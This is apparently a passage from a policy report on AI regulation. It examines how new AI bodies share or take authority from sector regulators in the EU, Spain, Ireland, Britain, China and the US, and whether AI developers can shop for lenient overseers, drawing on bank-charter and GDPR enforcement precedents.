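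An authority's advantage over a second tester shrinks when testing is poor. If the first tester finds only 20% of faults, adding either one raises the share of faults that developers fix from 10% to 18%. If the first tester finds less than 20%, a second tester is the better choice. By this reasoning, Britain would probably gain more from legal powers than from another institute, and the EU AI Office would gain more from testers.

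## Do new AI bodies displace sector regulators?

New AI bodies have taken little legal authority from sector regulators so far. The EU's AI Act required every member state to name its enforcers, and most gave the work to existing regulators. Whether AI bodies draw staff and money away from older regulators, or make them slower to act, is harder to establish because governments publish little about either.

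Displacement can mean three things. A regulator may lose *legal authority*, for example if parliament gives an AI agency the medicines regulator's power to approve diagnostic software. It may keep its powers but lose *staff and money*, because its data scientists move to the AI agency or the finance ministry decides that AI is no longer the regulator's job. Or it may lose *initiative*, when both bodies have the power and the staff to act on a faulty product but each waits for the other.

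A regulator's loss of authority or money shows up in statutes or budgets, but a loss of initiative leaves almost no record because regulators rarely announce that they chose not to open a case.

### Europe's centralised and distributed models

Cabas Arráiz sorts 30 European countries by how they enforce the AI Act. Twenty of them, including Ireland, France, Italy and Sweden, have a distributed model, in which existing regulators each supervise AI in their own field. Eight have a centralised model with one main authority: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain. Bulgaria and Iceland had not settled their arrangements.

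Countries that centralise AI oversight rarely create a new agency to do it, so a bank supervisor that loses influence over AI there usually loses it to another established regulator.

Spain created an AI agency, AESIA, but it would share supervision with existing regulators. The government calls this system decentralised in the preamble to its AI bill, which the lower house of parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados, published in June 2026. Safety authorities would keep the products they already inspect, such as toys and lifts. The data protection agency would supervise AI in border control and biometric identification, the judges' governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and AESIA would supervise the rest. Cabas Arráiz calls the same system centralised because AESIA leads it. Both descriptions are fair, but the government's is more useful for working out who would inspect a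 given product.

The AI Act encourages this division. By default, Article 74 assigns oversight of AI in regulated products to the authorities that already regulate those products, and oversight of AI in financial services to financial supervisors. A government that wanted one agency to oversee all AI would have to depart from that default.

According to the Spanish news site esmartcity.es (2025), the March 2025 draft of the bill gave oversight of AI in elections to the Central Electoral Board. The 2026 bill gives it to AESIA instead. This is the closest the Spanish plans come to taking authority from an existing body, although the board had never exercised the role it lost.

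In Ireland, by contrast, the new body shares oversight with many existing regulators. Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for the Irish parliament, explain that the government chose a distributed model in March 2025 to use the knowledge of existing regulators. By September it had named 15 authorities, including the Central Bank, the railway regulator and two ministers. Nine more bodies, among them the Ombudsman for Children, protect fundamental rights. Two organisations are on both lists, so 22 have some role, not counting the new AI Office of Ireland.

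The first outline of the Irish law, in February 2026, would have made the new AI Office a market surveillance authority. The law firm William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) explains that the bill ministers published in June dropped that role and left the office to coordinate the other authorities. The firm adds that the AI Act requires each country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The office is also Ireland's single point of contact, so Ireland may be breaking the Act. President Catherine Connolly has since signed the bill, according to the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The new law leaves all enforcement to the existing regulators.

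Italy's 2025 AI law mixes the two approaches. It makes the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority but leaves financial services to the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators.

### A faulty credit score in Spain and Ireland

Suppose a bank refuses loans to people who have recently moved house because its AI system gives them unfairly low scores. The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Once its high-risk rules apply, suppliers of such systems must check data quality, manage risks and make human oversight possible.

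| Task | Spain, under the 2026 bill | Ireland, under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the system and punish a breach | Banco de España, the central bank | Central Bank of Ireland |
| Deal with misuse of personal data | Data protection agency | Data Protection Commission |
| Coordinate | AESIA | AI Office of Ireland |

The central bank leads in both countries, although Spain has a celebrated AI agency, AESIA, and the other country spread the work across 15 authorities. Government slides in *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), from the Spanish prime minister's office, describe AESIA as an "arbiter" and stress that Spain is not creating a new network of supervisors. Both central banks could impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules.

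The differences are mostly procedural. A Spanish customer could complain through a single window at AESIA without having to work out which regulator to contact. An Irish customer could also take the dispute to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, one of the nine rights bodies, which can ask the Central Bank of Ireland for the system's documentation. The Central Bank would punish the bank through the procedure it already uses for other breaches of financial rules.

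The models differ more when the company is not a bank, such as a phone company that scores customers before offering them a contract. In Spain, AESIA is the fallback for systems that the bill does not assign, although the central bank might claim the case because the 2025 draft assigned it creditworthiness scoring as a subject. Ireland's AI Office cannot take such a case, so the sector regulators would have to agree on who leads. Having a fallback authority is an advantage of the Spanish model, and it does not reduce the central bank's powers.

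Neither country could use these powers yet. Spain's bill was still before a parliamentary committee in August 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026), and the high-risk rules do not apply in the EU until December 2027. Until then, borrowers who are refused credit depend on older law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human review of automated assessments. Data protection and financial regulators therefore currently have almost the same roles in dealing with faulty credit scores as they would without an AI body.

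### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The clearest transfer of authority in Europe is from national regulators to Brussels. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave the EU AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems, in addition to its existing control over general-purpose models. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The second is AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or is itself such a service. The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

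| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot, built on its own model | EU AI Office |
| AI inside a very large platform or search engine | EU AI Office |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The product's existing regulator |
| Credit scoring that a bank develops and uses | National financial supervisor |
| AI in machinery | Existing authorities, mainly under machinery law |
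| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities |

The law makes exceptions to the rule on developers' own systems. National authorities still oversee AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions. Older regulators have the most specialised knowledge in these fields, so lawmakers avoided displacing them.

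The exceptions still leave some awkward cases. For example, a model developer might sell banks a credit-scoring product built on its own model. The EU AI Office would supervise the developer because it is not a financial institution, while the bank using the product would remain under its national supervisor. If the scores turned out to be unfair, the national supervisor could act against the bank, but the AI Office would hold the power to make the developer fix the product.

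A national authority that suspects a problem with a system under the EU AI Office's control has to send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to decide whether it will act. Supporters can point out that a developer deals with one supervisor instead of 27, and that no single government can favour a local company. But a national regulator that has found a problem may have to wait months while it continues. The AI Office is also short of staff, and although the law provides for "adequate resources", the amount is left to the normal EU budget process.

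Centralising the work in Brussels does not remove every barrier either. The Commission also enforces the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Investigators can use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore open two investigations into a search engine's AI summaries and be unable to share evidence freely between them.

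For machinery, authority moved in the opposite direction, from the general AI law to sector law. Lawmakers exempted AI-enabled machines from most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify other products whose own safety rules are strict enough to replace parts of the AI Act.

#### The delay

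The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to name the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

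For some systems the exemption could last much longer. If a company puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling and using that type under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. The bank in the example could therefore keep using its faulty scoring system after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators count retraining a system on new data as a significant change.

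#### What national authorities can enforce now

That leaves national authorities with a short list of AI Act duties:

- Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 the list has also covered AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.
- Transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, for example, and must mark AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.
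- Companies must support their staff in learning about AI.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amended Act, lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. This slightly overstates the case, because the old staff training duty required companies to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, while the new one doesn't guarantee any particular level.

National authorities have even these duties only for systems that the EU AI Office does not supervise. They handle a small company's app that undresses people in photos if it is built on someone else's model, but the AI Office handles the same feature inside X, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. National authorities have lost supervision of the best-known chatbots and platforms, and their main job, checking high-risk systems, does not start for another year.

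Existing regulators keep all their powers under other laws, however. The amended Act leaves data protection law untouched, so the Irish Data Protection Commission can still investigate a chatbot that misuses personal data.

### Staff and money

No government appears to have published figures on how many people have left sector regulators for AI bodies. The UK institute has hired senior staff from frontier developers, which suggests that the best-funded institutes compete for staff mainly with companies. An AI body that pays ordinary civil service salaries may instead recruit from existing regulators, such as the data protection office.

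There is better evidence that governments give existing regulators new AI duties without much new money. Ireland's February outline included a levy to fund the work, but William Fry notes that the published bill left it out. The AI Act requires each country's authorities to have staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, so Ireland's 15 authorities now have to find them. If each authority hired only two specialists, Ireland would need 30, and the railway regulator's two might see very few cases.

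One of the Irish AI Office's tasks is to help sector regulators get technical and legal expertise. It will strengthen them if it builds a shared team, but weaken them if it recruits their staff for its own work on promoting innovation and public awareness, which the law also assigns to it. Its board took office only in August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026), so it has no record to judge.

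An unusual provision in Spain's bill would let AESIA temporarily take over the role of a product-safety authority that reports it lacks the means to supervise AI. This would close gaps quickly, and only at the authority's request. But a ministry that knows AESIA can step in has less reason to pay for its own experts, and a temporary arrangement could become permanent without parliament voting to move the power. The provision does not cover banking, so it would not affect the credit-scoring case.

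### Does each regulator wait for the other?

There is no systematic evidence that AI bodies have made sector regulators more passive. A good test would compare the number of AI investigations that regulators opened before and after their country set up an AI body. Nobody seems to have done this, and the results would be hard to interpret because AI use has grown so fast over the same period.

In the best-known early case, an existing regulator acted alone. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. At the time, there was no AI authority the regulator could have deferred to. Today the same officials might wonder whether the problem belongs to the EU AI Office, although they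 would still have the same legal powers.

Overlapping roles make such hesitation more likely. William Fry warns companies whose systems span several fields to expect more than one Irish regulator, with the rules on complaints and cooperation deciding which one leads. The EU's four-month limit at least gives a national authority a date by which it will know whether Brussels intends to act. Without a similar deadline, national regulators could pass a difficult case between them for much longer.

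### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain decided against a general AI regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy from 2018, when a parliamentary committee judged existing rules sufficient, to a July 2022 paper in which the government told regulators to govern the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". Regulators were to focus on serious risks and prefer guidance to new rules. The government likewise gave the powers to police online harms to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and dropped a plan for a new body.

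Existing regulators can act without waiting for a new law. If a British bank's scoring system is unfair, the Financial Conduct Authority already has power over the bank, and the Information Commissioner's Office already has power over its use of personal data.

Ministers acknowledged from the start, in 2021, that regulators might take contradictory approaches and that overlapping mandates might burden companies. In 2020, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition and financial regulators had set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to share good practice and avoid duplication. The forum helps its members agree, but it cannot give them powers they lack. AI in recruitment, for example, has no regulator of its own, so equality and data protection law each cover part of the problem.

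Money and expertise have been bigger problems. In February 2024 the UK government offered regulators a total of £10 million to develop their AI skills. A few months later, the House of Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient. The new AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million. The figures show that ministers were keener to fund the institute than the regulators' AI work, but not that the institute took money from the regulators, because ministers made the two decisions separately.

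Most of Britain's sector regulators still have the legal authority they had before 2023, but they lack the ability to examine a modern AI system closely. The AI Security Institute could help by lending them staff and tests. Its remit now focuses on security, however, so a regulator investigating biased hiring software can expect limited help.

### China's internet regulator

China gave its strongest AI powers to an existing body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already controlled online content. The administration wrote rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic images and audio in 2023. In August 2023, it and six other agencies brought in rules for generative AI services offered to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator, which can order a provider to correct or suspend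 its service. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

Few AI bodies can stop a product from reaching the public. The Chinese regulator gained that ability quickly because it already had inspectors, local offices and authority over the internet companies building AI models. China's AI safety association, which began in 2025, has no comparable powers. It is mainly a network of existing research organisations that represents the country abroad.

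The drawback is that an existing regulator brings its old priorities to AI. The Chinese assessments focus closely on whether a service produces politically forbidden content. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little about a dangerous model before its release. An existing regulator can have great power over AI and still leave the same gap as the EU's law.

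### The American medical device regulator

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and agencies rely on powers from older statutes, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used its authority over medical devices longer than most AI bodies have existed. In 2018 it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. It had reviewed a study of 900 patients, in which the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

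The FDA has also adapted its methods. A company normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device, which suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve plans for future changes. A manufacturer describes what it will alter, how it will test the result and what limits it will respect. Once the plan is approved, it can update the software within those limits without a new review each time. This change did not require an AI agency, and one without experience of medical devices might have struggled to design it.

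The FDA's record has weaknesses too. It clears most AI devices because they resemble something already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed FDA staff, including reviewers of AI devices, then invited some of them back within days. Government-wide cuts caused that loss of expertise, not a new AI body, so a regulator's budget can be a greater threat to its work on AI than a rival agency.

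The law also limits the FDA to products that their makers intend for medical use. The FDA can demand evidence from a company that sells software to diagnose skin cancer, but its authority is doubtful when a patient sends a general chatbot a photo of a mole, because the developer may never have marketed the chatbot as a medical device.

### Models that belong to no sector

Supporters of a dedicated AI authority point out that a general model can give medical, legal and financial advice, but no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. A fault in the model can spread to thousands of products. Each regulator can tell companies in its field to stop using the model, but none can make the developer fix it.

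Some dangers arise outside any regulated activity. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the health regulator can ask whether the hospital protected itself properly, but it has no authority over the company that released the model. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that Britain needs a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, alongside the sector regulators that govern its use.

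Defenders of sector regulation reply that most harm from AI happens where regulators already have authority, such as in banks, clinics, workplaces and benefits offices. The regulators' staff know how wrong decisions affect people, and they can already inspect these organisations. An AI institute could measure how often a scoring system refuses people who have moved house, but a financial supervisor is better placed to judge whether the refusals reflect a real risk of default. Existing regulators can sometimes oversee general-purpose models too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used its ordinary consumer-protection powers to demand information from seven companies about their companion chatbots, including how the companies protect children.

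The claim about "most harm" is plausible but hard to prove. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports, which seldom cover refused loans, so they probably undercount the everyday harms that sector regulators deal with. But the number of incidents is a poor measure of severity. A thousand unfair credit decisions and one attack that shuts down a hospital network are both serious, and preventing unfair credit decisions does not help prevent such an attack.

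The disagreement is largely about who can control the risk. A bank can test its scoring system, override it or buy another one, so a financial supervisor with power over the bank can usually get the problem fixed. But a hospital has no control over the model an attacker uses against it. Only the developer can change that model or restrict access to it, so a regulator needs power over the developer. By this reasoning, a government can create an AI authority for the most capable models and leave credit scoring and medical devices with their existing regulators, which is close to how the EU divides oversight.

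Many products concern both sector regulators and AI bodies. A bank may build an AI adviser for customers on a general model whose training data it has never seen, and the adviser may start giving worse advice after the developer updates the model. The financial supervisor can order the bank to switch the adviser off, but it needs information from the developer to find out what went wrong. For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model ask the EU AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

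## Can companies shop for the most lenient regulator?

Banks have shopped for lenient regulators, but there appears to be no clear case of an AI developer doing the same. Each of the main AI laws applies to anyone who offers a model in its territory, so a developer gains little by moving its headquarters. It has more freedom to shop around where it picks its own tester, certifier or auditor.

### What forum shopping requires

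Forum shopping means choosing where to locate, register or submit to testing in order to get the most lenient overseer. It benefits a company only if the company can choose its overseer, the overseers really differ in strictness, and other jurisdictions recognize the chosen overseer's decision. Without that recognition, the company would still have to satisfy the stricter overseer.

The American credit card industry met all three conditions around 1980. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate that its home state allowed. South Dakota then abolished its cap on rates, and in 1981 Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. The move was worthwhile only because the ruling let the bank charge customers across the country rates that many of their own states prohibited.

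A company's motive for moving is harder to establish. Companies may move for tax, staff or customers, and they are unlikely to announce that they want a softer regulator. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as better treatment after the move.

### How American banks choose their examiners

The United States lets banks pick their supervisor. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) explains that a bank chooses a national or state charter (its licence to operate) and, if it picks a state charter, whether to join the Federal Reserve System. Those decisions determine which of three federal agencies oversees it. Banks with a state charter also answer to a state regulator.

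Comparing banks under different regulators would not show which regulator is stricter, because risky banks may choose the lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014) avoided this problem by using a rule from the 1990s under which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose whose turn it is, so if its rating tends to worsen when the federal examiners arrive, the cause is probably the examiners and not the bank.

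Examiners rate banks from 1 (no concern) to 5 (urgent concern). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, although both applied the same rules. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

The difference affected how banks behaved. Under federal examiners, banks reported more capital and more bad loans, while their lending grew at the same rate. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation larger gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress, though they caution that this link may not be causal.

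State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about jobs. A shortage of money and trained staff also made them more lenient. The study found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

These results show that two overseers can apply the same rules very differently, but not that banks exploit the difference, because the study was designed so that banks had no choice of overseer.

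#### Banks that switched

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that chose their regulator by switching between national and state charters. About two-thirds of national banks with a mediocre rating of 3 got a better one at their next examination if they switched to a state charter, compared with only about a third of those that stayed. Switching in the other direction also helped. Half of the state banks that switched got an upgrade, compared with a third of those that stayed.

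The raw figures could overstate the effect of switching on ratings, since regulators are supposed to accept only healthy banks. Rezende therefore used regulators' fees, which vary with a bank's size and give some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. The effect remained large. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that their new regulators had rated them too generously.

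Colonial Bank, for example, changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008. Its national regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), was moving to downgrade the bank's rating when it left for a state charter in 2008. The bank failed a year later.

Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, made the most notorious switch. In November 2006 it announced that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reports that the company said it wanted a single main regulator focused on housing. Others in the industry suspected that it also wanted lighter supervision. Six weeks earlier, the banking agencies had issued guidelines on unconventional mortgages, and one thrift executive described the OTS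 as "a little more relaxed". The OTS also had a stronger legal claim to override state laws.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a later official finding that Countrywide left because the OCC was increasingly scrutinizing its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked loans whose balance could rise each month. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash, concluded that letting firms pick their regulators had become "a race to the weakest supervisor". In 2010 Congress abolished the OTS and made it harder for banks to switch regulators.

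#### Reasons for doubt

The OTS also lost business. In 2006 Citigroup decided to move $174 billion of assets out of thrift charters, nearly twice what Countrywide brought in. David Zaring, a legal scholar, reported in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that he and Dain Donelson had found little evidence that the agency competed by being lenient. Publicly traded thrifts did only slightly worse than publicly traded banks in 2008, if at all, and institutions that had switched regulators did about as well as the rest.

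Their samples of switchers were small, as Zaring acknowledges. Average returns are also a poor guide to the largest failures. Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift under the OTS, collapsed in September 2008, and congressional investigators blamed much of the failure on its regulators' delay in acting. Rezende's evidence is stronger because it covers many more banks and deals directly with why they switched.

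Some firms want a strict regulator. The University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* (2019) describes research in which many new banks chose the toughest agency to improve their reputation, whether or not their own controls were strong.

### Ireland and the EU's data protection rules

The GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, lets a company influence which regulator oversees it. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU base. This lead authority runs the investigation and drafts a decision that applies across the EU. Other national regulators can object, and a board of all the national regulators settles disputes by vote.

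Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads the cases against them. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that the commission was the lead authority in 164 major cases by May 2021 and had left 98% of them unresolved. It had sent only four draft decisions to the other regulators in three years.

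The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the campaign group behind that figure, later found that other regulators had overruled 75% of the commission's decisions in EU-level cases and demanded tougher action (ICCL, 2023). Only one other country's regulator had ever been overruled, and only once. The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) also reports the group's finding that the commission settled 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution" instead of enforcement. The overruling rate is based on a small number of decisions, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Other regulators were lenient too, since 64% of all enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were only reprimands.

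Low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce explain the companies' choice of Ireland better than regulator shopping does. Google set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, before any lead-authority rule existed. The rule still gave them a regulator whose country depended heavily on their jobs and taxes, which put it in a position similar to that of state bank examiners who worried about local unemployment.

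#### Large fines, small payments

Ireland has since become the EU's biggest source of data protection fines. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, almost four times as much as France, including eight of the ten largest. Some of the pressure for these fines came from outside Ireland. In the record case, a €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, the Irish regulator had not proposed a fine until the European Data Protection Board required one.

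Ireland had collected only about €20 million of its data protection fines by January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The Data Protection Commission (2026) explains that a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and that an appeal stops collection. A company can therefore postpone paying an Irish fine for years, even when the regulator is strict. This doesn't prove that Ireland is lenient, because a company could appeal a fine anywhere.

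#### The new deadlines

The EU has now changed the procedure but not which regulator leads. Under the final text of the new regulation (Council of the European Union, 2025), a national regulator that receives a cross-border complaint has six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority. That authority then has six weeks to confirm its role or, if regulators disagree, refer the dispute to the European board. Every complaint must end in a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. A regulator may close a case early if the company has stopped the violation, but the complainant has four weeks to object.

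McMahon's *New regulation to streamline cross border GDPR enforcement* gives a 15-month limit for investigations, with a possible 12-month extension in complex cases. Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* says the rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027. The rules reduce the benefit of having a slow regulator, but a company can still choose where to put its headquarters.

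### Which AI overseers can a company choose?

The same three conditions show where forum shopping could occur in AI.

| Setting | Choice of overseer | Difference in strictness | Recognition elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Yes, through the charter | Yes | Nationwide |
| EU data protection | Yes, through the location of the main EU base | Critics think so | Across the EU |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | No | Probably | National restrictions can spread |
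| General-purpose AI models in the EU | No | Only one overseer | Across the EU |
| US state frontier laws | No | Small | None |
| AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Auditors under the White House pledges | Yes | Probably | Any auditor counts |

#### Within the EU

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act does not give one country's authority the lead in supervising a company across the EU. Once the high-risk rules apply, an Irish company that sells hiring software in Spain will answer to Spanish authorities for its sales there. If they find the software dangerous, they can restrict it in Spain and notify the other countries. Unless someone objects within three months, the others must restrict it too. If someone does, the Commission decides. A lenient authority's inaction therefore doesn't stop stricter authorities from acting, and their decisions can spread across the EU.

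Certification gives companies more choice. Some high-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices, need approval from an independent certifier. The manufacturer can choose any qualified certifier in the EU, and the certificate is valid in every member state. Manufacturers could use this choice to find a lenient certifier. In 2012, undercover journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found a medical device certifier willing to approve a fictitious hip implant modelled on a recalled product. The EU has since tightened its rules on device certifiers, but most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, need no outside certifier.

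For general-purpose models, lawmakers removed the choice by giving the Commission exclusive power. The AI Act's preamble justifies this by the need to pool expertise at EU level. A national lead authority would also have repeated the GDPR's problem, because most large developers would probably have had the same regulator. The EU took a similar approach in 2022, when it put the Commission in charge of enforcing the largest online platforms' most important duties. The drawback is that no stricter national authority can step in if the Commission is lenient. The Digital Omnibus extended this drawback to most chatbots that developers build on their own models.

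The nearest thing to forum shopping in AI arose under data protection law. Italy's regulator, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no main base in the EU and any national regulator could act. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called this the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. Because OpenAI had established its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, the Garante sent the file to the Irish regulator, which became responsible for any continuing violations (Garante, 2024).

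Opening a Dublin office while it was under investigation may even have spared OpenAI a fine. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, an entry on a personal website, says that a Rome court cancelled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland had become the lead authority. But there is no evidence that OpenAI chose Dublin for this reason, and most of its large competitors already had offices there.

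Ireland does not seem to be a lenient choice for AI companies either. In 2025 its Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025*. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reported another inquiry in February, into X and its Grok chatbot.

#### Among US states

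American company law shows how states can compete for business. A company that operates entirely in Texas can incorporate in Delaware, and courts elsewhere will apply Delaware law to disputes between its directors and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

State laws on frontier AI work differently because they apply to developers wherever they are based. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,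 beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still have to comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws. To escape them, it would have to give up customers in states with about 72 million people, a fifth of the US population. The differences between the laws are also too small to matter much. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's longer deadline, and an audit that Illinois requires will examine the same company that sells in Texas. In practice, the strictest state tends to set the standard for the others. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules.

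Developers that dislike these laws therefore have more reason to lobby Washington than to move. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove all three at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't cancel a state law. The three main proposals in Congress in December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place.

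Pre-emption would allow forum shopping if Congress let each developer choose between federal and state supervision, as it does with banks, but not if every company had the same federal overseer. Countrywide's move to the OTS involved both forum shopping and pre-emption, since the OTS was thought to be more relaxed and better able to override state laws.

#### Testers and auditors

Developers have the most freedom with AI safety institutes because access is voluntary. They can decide which institute sees a model, when it gets access and what it can publish. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't go through separate tests in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. The US institute had barely begun work, while the British one was already testing models. But Clegg's stated reason was duplication,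 and a company could reasonably prefer its own government's testers.

Developers gain little by choosing a lenient institute because none of them issues licences. A good result in London does not excuse a developer from its duties under the EU AI Act or Californian law. The benefit is to the developer's reputation, which is a reason to choose a respected tester, as the new banks did when they chose the toughest agency. The risk is greater if governments start to accept another institute's tests in place of their own. They would then need a minimum standard for the tests, or developers would have a reason to seek out the easiest.

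Private auditors are a more immediate problem because companies will choose their own under the White House pledges. All three conditions could hold there, since the White House has not said it will reject a weak audit. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and investors trusted the ratings.

There is good experimental evidence on how to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report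 falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way, although there are far fewer qualified AI auditors than pollution auditors.

### Leaving a market or threatening to leave

People sometimes describe any company's response to strict rules as forum shopping, but a company that *withdraws or delays a product* gives up customers. It does not gain access to them through a softer regulator. AI companies have done this several times in Europe:

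- OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023, after the Garante's order.
- Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Ireland's regulator had complained that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.
- In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts, at the Irish regulator's request, and postponed its AI assistant in the EU. A month later it said it would withhold new models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation.
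- Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

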